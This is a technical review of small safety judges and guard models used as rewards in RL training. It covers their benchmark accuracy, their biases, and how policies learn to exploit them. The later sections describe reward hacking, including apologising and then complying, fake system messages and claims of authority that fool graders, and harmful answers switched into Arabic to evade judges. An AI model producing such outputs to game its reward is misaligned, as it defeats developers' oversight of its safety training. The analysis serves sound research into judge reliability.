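Small reward models do about as well as much larger ones on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports results for RewardBench's safety section. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, got 92.7% of the pairs right. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model got 92.2%, and GPT-4o, which wasn't trained specifically for this task, got 88.1%. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model got 92.6%. Another fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, RAMO, ranked first overall among more than 160 models on the leaderboard in January 2025, according to *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025).

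These figures are from 2024 and early 2025, so they give little evidence of how small models compare with today's large ones. The pairs are also fairly easy. Many compare a refusal with an answer, and a model can get most of those right by recognising refusals and judging roughly when they are appropriate. But during training, the judge often has to rank several answers that all comply with the same prompt.

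### Differences in content rules

Llama Guard 3 scores 89.8 on XSTest and 45.2 on SafeRLHF. Every guard model in the table except PolyGuard does much worse on SafeRLHF than on XSTest, so SafeRLHF may be harder or contain a different share of harmful responses. But the drop is 45 points for Llama Guard 3, 23 for the largest Qwen3Guard and almost nothing for PolyGuard. All the guard models judged the same responses, so these differences must come from the models. The obvious possibility is that some learned content rules closer to SafeRLHF's than others did.

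This explanation fits cases where a model does best on its own developers' benchmark. NemoGuard, from the team that built the Aegis 2.0 benchmark, has the highest score of any model on it, 87.6, but averages only 78.1 overall. Qwen's researchers found a similar mismatch on prompts, where WildGuard agrees well with the Aegis labels but flags far too many prompts by the standards of OpenAI's moderation dataset. They suspect that some dataset builders want to block risky prompts before the model answers, while others would let borderline prompts through and trust the model to answer them safely.

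Qwen introduced the "controversial" label to address this problem. Its researchers had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a guard model reclassify some borderline cases from unsafe to safe, and they used this effect to find such cases. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the researchers marked an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed.

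A developer can then decide how strict to be without retraining the guard model. In Qwen's test of the 4B model, the label raised the best available F1 from 71.1 to 80.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts with permissive labels. On responses, F1 rose only from 67.9 to 70.0 on SafeRLHF and fell by 0.7 on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Two settings can't reproduce every organisation's content rules, and Qwen's two models may have agreed on a response that one company forbids and another allows.

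Writing new content rules in a judge's prompt is a more direct way to change the rules it applies, but it works less well than one would expect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges different written rules and counted how many verdicts changed. Most of the judges were general chat models, some large or closed, and three were guard models. In the main experiments the judges classified prompts, but the pattern was the same for responses.

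Removing the rules changed the judges' accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Alloula and colleagues also tried two altered sets of rules. In the first, any mention of self-harm became safe and any mention of sexual content became unsafe. In the second, even neutral information on a sensitive subject became unsafe. On the multilingual test set, the new rules should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

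The judges could follow the rules when the task didn't look like a safety task. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most judges also perfectly applied an absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. Llama Guard and Nvidia's guard model did poorly even on that rule, probably because their training had firmly fixed the meaning of "unsafe".

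In reinforcement learning, a developer can therefore write careful content rules into a small judge's prompt and still train the policy on someone else's rules. The developer can easily check for this beforehand by changing one rule and seeing whether the affected verdicts change. If they don't, the developer can try neutral class names or fine-tune the judge on examples that follow the intended rules.

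Some disagreement with people comes from gaps in the judges' knowledge. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts around slang and events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 by an average of 0.06, while an irrelevant explanation did not noticeably lower it.

### Comparisons with human labels

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared four open judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 responses from a jailbreak benchmark, half of them harmful.

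| Judge | Accuracy | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 92% | 4% | 12% |
| HarmBench classifier 13B | 83% | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70% | 50% | 10% |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 do very well here, but a false-alarm rate of 12% is high for a judge used as a reward. At that rate, in the earlier example of 10,000 responses with 200 harmful ones, WildGuard would catch 196 of the harmful responses and wrongly penalise 1,176 harmless ones. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because the test responses come from jailbreak collections, where harmless responses are likely to be harder to recognise than everyday answers. WildGuard's 12% is also based on only six responses out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Eiras and colleagues add that some of the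 judges may have trained on this benchmark or very similar data. The judges' accuracy also depends on how the responses are worded, even when their content is the same.

Prompted chat models agreed less with people in a test that asked them to compare two responses. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), trained annotators decided which response in each of 2,303 pairs was safer, or whether they tied. Eleven judges agreed with the human verdict 62% to 71% of the time. Llama 3 8B reached 66%, compared with 71% for Llama 3 70B and 68% for GPT-4o, so in 2024 a small open model was already close to the large closed ones. On the 108 pairs about self-harm, no judge reached 60%.

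These results are lower than RewardBench's partly because ties were allowed and the pairs came from ordinary models answering the same prompt. The annotators had studied a detailed rubric with many examples, while the judges had a short instruction and two examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in instructions, though Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that a longer prompt might not have closed it.

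### How much people agree with each other

People also disagree about safety, which limits what any judge's score can mean. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators labelled 27,819 requests and candidate answers involving images as "allow", "warn", "review" or "refuse", and agreed on 85.5% of them. Only 518 of their 4,032 disagreements were between the two middle options, "warn" and "review". In the rest, at least one annotator chose "allow" or "refuse".

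If two people agree on 86% of yes/no safety labels, and each errs independently and equally often, then each is wrong about 8% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with either one only about 92% of the time. Majority votes and adjudication reduce this problem, which is why most benchmarks use one or the other. Still, when top-ranked guard models differ by one or two points, the higher-scoring model could easily just be better at imitating the annotators' mistakes.

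Human disagreement doesn't explain every low score. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, the two specialists agreed with each other on 97% of the pairs involving child sexual abuse material, but the best judge agreed with the human verdict on 78% of those pairs, and Llama 3 8B on 73%.

### Agreement between judges

Two judges with similar benchmark scores can still rate the same model's safety very differently. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on 49,620 responses that Karnak 1, an Arabic chat model with 41 billion parameters, gave to harmful prompts.

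| Guard model | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 19.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.8% |

Most of the gap between the numbers of responses flagged by Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 disappears when "controversial" responses count as safe, but the two models don't necessarily flag the same ones. Even with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" responses as unsafe, only 3,407 responses were flagged by at least two of the three guard models. Llama Guard 4 flagged 4,388, so at least 981 of its flags (22%) were matched by neither of the other models, although strict Qwen3Guard flagged more than twice as many responses as Llama Guard 4.

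PolyGuard's figure is low because it caught only 6.7% of the responses that people had labelled harmful. Its accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points higher than if it had called every response safe. Qwen had measured PolyGuard's F1 at 77.2 on the Arabic part of PolyGuard's own response benchmark, so a developer who had read only that score would have had no reason to expect it to miss so many harmful responses.

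Abdelnasser and colleagues also found that PolyGuard reversed the ranking of the three chat models they compared. The model it rated safest was the one the other two guard models rated least safe. If PolyGuard had supplied the reward on these prompts, most of the harmful responses would have received the maximum reward.

### Accuracy on responses to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for open judges. It compares four of them with 6,642 human labels. Four open chat models wrote the labelled responses, some to plain harmful requests and some to jailbreak attacks. People rated each response from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. For one of them, JailJudge, AUC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on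 the attack, so no cut-off would have made it reliable. The HarmBench classifier was right 83% of the time in Eiras and colleagues' test, but here its accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests.

The way the researchers chose the responses explains much of this. To save labelling effort, they kept only responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People found just 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful, so most were false alarms. The filter had removed the ordinary refusals and other obvious cases that raise a judge's accuracy elsewhere, leaving responses that look harmful to a model. The result doesn't show that small judges are useless on normal data. It also leaves out the error that matters most for a safety reward, because the labellers never saw harmful responses that StrongREJECT had missed.

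Guard models' probabilities are also unreliable on such material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that guard models tend to be overconfident, especially on jailbreaks and on responses from unfamiliar models. A high probability of "safe" is therefore weakest as evidence on the kind of response that a changing policy might start to produce.

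Asking several judges may not solve this, because their errors overlap. On some kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, this would have been about the same as the judge's overall accuracy, but for one judge it fell to 17%.

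## Which biases does a small judge pass on to the policy?

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a judge's error has no effect on the policy if it raises or lowers all their scores equally. A bias toward apologies or long answers does affect the policy, because those features vary between responses. GRPO can push the policy strongly toward such features even when the judge's bias is slight.

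### What GRPO removes and what it keeps

Suppose the judge's score for response i is

s_i = q_i + e + k·f_i

Here q_i is the response's true quality, and e is an error that depends only on the prompt, as when a judge is too strict about all medical questions. The feature f_i might be the response's length, and k is the amount the judge adds for each unit of it. Subtracting the group's mean gives

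s_i − s̄ = (q_i − q̄) + k(f_i − f̄)

where a bar marks an average over the group. The prompt-level error e has gone, but the feature is still there. If all the responses are equally good, the first bracket is zero and the standard deviation of the scores is k times the standard deviation of the feature, σ_f. Dividing by it cancels k, so for any positive k

A_i = (f_i − f̄) / σ_f

The table uses four example responses with a true quality of 0.80, a prompt-level error of 0.10 and a bias of 0.01 for every 100 words. In the last two columns, the longest response instead has a true quality of 0.30.

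| Words | Score, all equally good | Advantage | Score, longest one worse | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | −1.34 | 0.91 | +0.53 |
| 200 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 0.92 | +0.58 |
| 300 | 0.93 | +0.45 | 0.93 | +0.63 |
| 400 | 0.94 | +1.34 | 0.44 | −1.73 |

When responses are equally good, length alone determines their advantages. A bias a tenth as large would produce the same advantages, and the effect fades only when the spread of scores gets close to the tiny constant that software adds to the denominator. When one response is worse, the difference in quality has a much larger effect than length, and the gap in advantage between the 100-word and 300-word responses shrinks from 1.79 to 0.10. A small bias therefore matters most when the policy's responses to a prompt are about equally good, which should happen more often as training makes the policy more consistent.

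Random noise in the scores is amplified just as much as bias, but it favours different responses each time, while a bias favours the same kind of response in every group.

Developers can avoid the amplification. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the longest of the four equally good responses gets only +0.015. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If that were 0.2, the longest response would get +0.075. With a 0/1 label, small biases also have no effect when every response is well above the cut-off, but they can still decide the verdict on responses close to it.

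### Apologies and disclaimers

Models often apologise when they refuse a request, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by showing each of their 11 judges a response and an altered copy and asking which was safer, when the correct verdict was always a tie. In one test, the copy opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, then gave the full original answer.

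The table gives the altered copy's net win rate, which is its wins minus its losses as a percentage of all comparisons. Llama 3 8B is the only one of the 11 judges known to have fewer than 14 billion parameters.

| Change to the response | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Range across 11 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | +48 | +66 | −49 to +97 |
| Same content in more words | +1 | +8 | −25 to +8 |
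| Invented source | +2 | −19 | −48 to +2 |
| Closing offer of more help | −1 | +5 | −17 to +10 |

This test suits GRPO well because it measures how consistently a judge leans one way, which is what matters once GRPO's division by the standard deviation has removed the size of the bias. By that measure, the apology is the feature a policy would be most likely to pick up from Llama 3 8B.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a more realistic test, using judges to compare responses from two models after adding the apology to one side. The apology raised that side's win rate by 12 points with Llama 3 8B as judge and by 6 points with Llama 3 70B. In four of the five model families, the smaller judge was more sensitive to the apology. However, these judges were 2024 models comparing pairs, and a guard model that labels one response at a time may behave differently.

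Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a dangerous request. All eight comply, but one apologises first. If the judge assigns that response a 12% probability of being "safe" and the others 10%, the apologetic response gets an advantage of +2.65, and the policy learns to apologise and then comply. But if one of the other seven responses is a real refusal that scores 95%, the refusal gets +2.65 and the apologetic response gets −0.32. The bias is therefore most dangerous on prompts that the policy never refuses.

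Disclaimers may work in a similar way. In several of the written judgments that Liao and colleagues published, the judge lets a response pass partly because it contains a warning. For example, Gemma-4-31B found no violation in a response that explained how to structure a lending service to avoid financial regulation, citing the response's strong legal warnings. These examples come from judges with 30 billion parameters or more. They show that the error happens, but because they were selected, they don't show how often.

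### Length

Length bias seems to be less of a problem in safety judging than the worked example might suggest. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model make responses longer without changing their meaning, Llama 3 8B showed almost no preference for either version, and several larger judges preferred the shorter one. In the comparison between two models' responses, no judge's win rates changed by more than 2.5 points.

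Earlier studies of general chat found that judges favour long answers, but the longer answers in those studies often contained more information, so the judges may have partly preferred the content. A policy trained with a separate helpfulness score could still learn to write longer answers from that score, even if length does not affect the safety judge's scores.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each of 300 responses to questions about regulated advice and automated decisions. The versions kept the same meaning, but some were longer or shorter, some were more formal, and some put the conclusion first. The judges nearly always gave the versions of a response the same safety verdict. But they also gave almost all the responses the same verdict, and their agreement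 beyond chance was much lower. All six judges were closed or had at least 27 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how much wording affects small judges.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

Judges also tend to prefer responses from related models, though this preference is hard to measure. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 general chat prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments.

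Awuni and colleagues found that every family's judge favored its own family's responses, by an average of 6.7 points. They compared how often a family's responses won with their own family's judge and with the other three judges. Yi's responses, for example, won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others, confuses bias with response quality. It made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst.

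That figure comes from judges of 27 to 72 billion parameters. Judges of 7 to 9 billion showed a preference of 4.6 points, and 6.6 points in a rerun with uncompressed versions and fewer prompts. Small judges therefore seem to have the bias to about the same degree as larger ones.

Other studies find more variation. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports relatively strong self-preference in two small judges, Gemma3-4B and InternVL2.5-8B. None of the three studies tested safety judgments.

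A judge's bias toward the policy's model family should mostly disappear in GRPO. All the responses in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus for that family raises every score equally, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The bias is a bigger problem when developers use a judge to compare policies from different families.

Part of the judge's preference for its own family may survive, however. Awuni and colleagues found that judges predicted text from their own family more easily, giving each token about twice the probability on average. When they accounted for this in their statistical model, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, since something else could explain both. But predictability varies between responses to the same prompt. If judges reward it, a policy would drift towards phrasing that its judge can easily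 predict, whichever family the judge belongs to.

### Language

Qwen tested guard models on harmful prompts and responses in several languages. Some models that do well in English did very badly in Arabic. The table gives F1 scores, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

| Guard model | Prompts, English | Prompts, Arabic | Responses, English | Responses, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 74.5 | 44.4 |
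| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.6 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 90.2 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |

An F1 of 17.3 means WildGuard's precision or its recall on Arabic prompts is at most 17.3%. Low recall is more likely, and if that is the problem, WildGuard misses more than four in five harmful prompts. The gap on responses is smaller but matters more when the model is used as a reward. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores 31 points higher than WildGuard on Arabic responses with less than a tenth of the parameters, so size doesn't explain the gap. Qwen translated its training data into 15 additional languages, which probably explains more. But PolyGuard, despite its good Arabic scores elsewhere, did not do well on Abdelnasser and colleagues' test.

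If a judge is merely more lenient in Arabic, GRPO removes the error, because the responses to an Arabic prompt are normally all in Arabic. The judge does more damage when it can't tell good responses from bad ones, which in the formula means replacing q_i with a·q_i, where a is close to zero. It then gives similar scores to responses of different quality, and dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to apologies and other surface features. Style biases should therefore be strongest in the languages a judge understands least. With 0/1 labels, every response in most Arabic groups would instead pass, and the policy would get no learning signal from those groups.

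A judge can also pass on a language bias, as it can a length bias, if the policy sometimes changes language. If one of eight answers to a harmful English request is in Arabic and the judge misses the harm, that answer gets the highest advantage in the group.

Larger judges aren't fully consistent across languages either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Google Translate to translate English responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. They then measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for safety verdicts on violence and other obvious harms. For verdicts on regulated advice and automated decisions, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58, excluding one judge that called every response safe. Some of the inconsistency may come from the translations.

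### The wording of the content rules

A prompted judge also reads a set of content rules, which stays the same throughout training. Rewording the rules can still affect the policy, because it changes the verdict on some responses and not on others. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where "policy" means the written rules, propose three principles for a reliable judge:

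- Rewording the rules without changing their meaning should not change verdicts.
- Making the rules more lenient should change verdicts from unsafe to safe, and hardly ever the other way.
- Any verdicts that do change under equivalent wording should concern ambiguous cases.

Weng and colleagues tested judges on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Their rewrites changed the sentence structure, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. Judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt again, so the researchers measured that rate separately and subtracted it.

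| Judge | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient rules | Flips on clear cases under equivalent rewrites, as a share of all flips | Policy Invariance Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 61.5% | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

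Moving the exceptions disrupted Claude Haiku and DeepSeek more than any other rewrite, flipping an extra 6.4% and 9.1% of their verdicts, respectively. Gemini was most sensitive to sentence structure, at 10.4%. Gemini's score is a range because many of its verdicts were unreadable, and the lower end counts those as flips.

The strict and lenient rules covered the same risks and differed only in phrases such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations". Nearly all the verdicts that changed under the lenient rules went from unsafe to safe, as they should. This seems to conflict with Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges barely react when the rules change what counts as unsafe. One possible explanation is that judges respond more to how strict the rules sound than to what they forbid, though the two studies used different judges and tasks.

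The Policy Invariance Score combines the three principles:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4F + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U))

F is the rate of extra flips, with negative values counted as zero. R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, and U is the share of flips in the table's fourth column. U has the largest effect on the total. GPT-5.6-sol changes its verdict no more often under rewrites than when it rereads the same prompt, but U alone lowers its score to 0.54. The separate components are therefore more informative than the total.

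Weng and colleagues recommend publishing both in a Judge Card, along with the model version, the audit date, the number of reruns and the method for reading verdicts. A card applies only to the rules it was made with. Of the four cheaper judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra flips under the first set of rules and the most under a second set.

None of these judges is a small open model, so the figures can't be applied to one. A developer can run the same check on a small judge by scoring a sample of the policy's responses under two or three equivalent versions of the rules. If the verdict on a response changes between versions, its reward depends on how the rules are written.

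### Long rule sets

Judges also apply a rule more leniently when it is one of many. Liao and colleagues had six judges check 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge checked every rule alone and then all 57 together. Depending on the judge, the rate of reported violations changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and it almost always fell when the judge had the whole set.

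In one case, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the chatbot urged the user to drive. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but none when it checked all 57 rules.

A judge is inconsistent here if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the verdict implied by its separate checks of each rule, where one violation is enough to fail a response. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. The increase doesn't prove that the judges are wrong when they read the full set, because there were no human verdicts to compare with and a judge that checks a single rule may look too hard for a violation. Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as being concise. But every judge was still inconsistent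 at least 20% of the time when only unsupported violations and missed violations of the 20 highest-ranking rules counted.

In a training run, this leniency would lead the judge to pass some failing responses. If the judge passed a whole group of failing responses, the policy would learn nothing about the broken rule. If it passed only those with a disclaimer, the policy would learn to add disclaimers. Liao and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

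Checking each rule separately avoids the problem, but a run with 76,800 rollouts would need about 4.4 million verdicts for 57 rules. Requiring the judge to write a verdict for each rule before the overall one made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent. Rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority worked better for the one judge tested, Gemma-4-31B. About a fifth of conversations became consistent, and 4% became inconsistent.

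Researchers can also train the judge to be more consistent. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a judge to give the same judgments when it scores many criteria at once as when it scores each one separately, which improved consistency across several model families. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward the judge when its overall verdict matched its separate checks, and Gemma-4-31B's inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%.

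They also trained Qwen3-8B, the only small judge in their work. Its inconsistency fell substantially too, but after training it found a violation in almost every conversation. With 57 checks, at least one usually finds a violation, so a judge can earn a high reward by always answering "yes". If such a judge provided a 0/1 reward, nearly every response would fail, and in most groups all the advantages would be zero.

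## How does a policy learn to exploit its judge?

A policy can learn to exploit its judge without searching for weaknesses. The judge mistakenly passes a few of the bad responses the policy samples, and GRPO makes similar responses more likely. Later training steps then contain more of them, so more pass. A judge's error therefore affects training only if the policy sometimes writes a response that triggers it. Researchers have used this fact to forecast which error a policy will exploit first, though in mathematics rather than safety training.

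### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy's real quality changes as it trains against an imperfect judge. Paying people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one of these smaller models at a time, while the gold model scored the policy's responses without affecting the reward.

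At first both scores rose. Later the small model's score went on rising while the gold score levelled off and fell, a pattern called overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where

- R(d) is the gold score, counted from zero at the starting policy;
- d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one;
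- α sets how fast the gold score rises early in training;
- β sets how quickly the gains shrink, and then turn into losses, as the policy moves away.

The formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Elsewhere, the formula gives a peak gold score at d = e^(α/β − 1) and a return to the starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to a score of 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20.

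Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed, so training could go on for longer and reach a higher peak. More training data for the reward model also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores.

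They also found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error unrelated to the response wouldn't produce the fall, because the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the reward model's score.

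*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, the size of judge developers use today. They argue that the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 nearly doubles log M. By this rule, 500 times as much data justifies allowing only about twice the KL divergence, which would raise the largest possible gain by about 40%.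 Their measurements fitted √log M closely, but they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

### Which errors a policy can learn

These formulas describe averages and don't show which of a judge's errors will do damage, and many errors do very little. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad responses and fails 12% of good ones, at random. A bad response then earns 0.10 on average and a good one earns 0.88. The gap is 0.78 instead of 1, which still gives GRPO a usable signal. In general, the gap is 1 minus the false-pass rate minus the false-alarm rate, and learning goes in the right direction as long as the gap is positive.

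Some policies can tolerate a lot of such noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies mostly on mathematics and code, reports a run in which the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Other models tolerate less, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

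An error tied to some feature of the response is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce the feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested this by building such triggers into an otherwise correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain programming term, accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the clean checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with a polite word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy depended on the size of the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the policy used the trigger before training.

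### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned a similar product into a forecast for real judges. They call it exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of responses per training step. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show a given pattern, and f is the judge's false-pass rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of false passes per step for that pattern when training begins.

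The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. Training ran for 300 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, so N was 256. The judge compared each answer with the correct one. Six of the seven judges had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the seventh had 35 billion.

Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. These include a lone punctuation mark, random characters, a bare claim that the answer is correct, a fake system message, an instruction to the grader, and an opening line that introduces reasoning that never follows. Before training, they measured f by giving each judge an example of every kind on 471 problems, and p by sampling 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems.

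The policy normally almost never writes these worthless answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the share of each kind of worthless answer between 0.3%, 1.2% and 4% of the examples. Each kind was therefore rare in one version and common in another, while the judge's false-pass rate for it stayed the same.

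They later ran a simpler test with only two patterns in the fine-tuning data. In one of those runs the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and the figures before training were these:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-pass rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claim that the answer is correct, with a proof promised but not given | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

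The policy learned to exploit the claim of authority, which took hold at step 60. A test of the judge alone would have singled out the empty promise of a proof, which the judge accepts nine times in ten, but the claim of authority has more than twice the exposure (undeserved passes per step). Lyu and colleagues had forecast step 82, with a window from 44 to 153. Their timing rule is close to 280 divided by the exposure, which fits the idea that a pattern needs a few hundred undeserved passes before it takes over.

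The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. A type of wrong answer counted as an exploit once cases that the judge accepted had become at least five percentage points more common in two successive checks.

| Measured before training | Runs in which it named the first exploit | AUC, 24 runs with the four main judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
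| False-pass rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

Measured by AUC, the false-pass rate alone separates the exploited patterns from the rest quite well, but it is worse at predicting which of several accepted patterns the policy will end up exploiting. A judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict exploitation, since its AUC was below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

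The 12 runs are not fully independent because they started from only three versions of the policy, but each of the six two-pattern runs had its own starting policy. In all six, exposure correctly identified the first exploit, and the forecast window included the step at which it took hold.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for easy ones. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which problem set they used, seven had an exploit on the hard set and none had one on the easy set.

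Part of the reason is the size of the advantage. Suppose one worthless answer passes and the other seven responses in its group fail. The mean reward is 0.125, so the lone pass is 0.875 above it. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.875² + 7 × 0.125² = 0.875. Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.354, and 0.875/0.354 is 2.47. (Dividing by eight, another common convention, gives the 2.65 of the earlier examples.) If a share q of the group passes, the general formula for a pass is

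A = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

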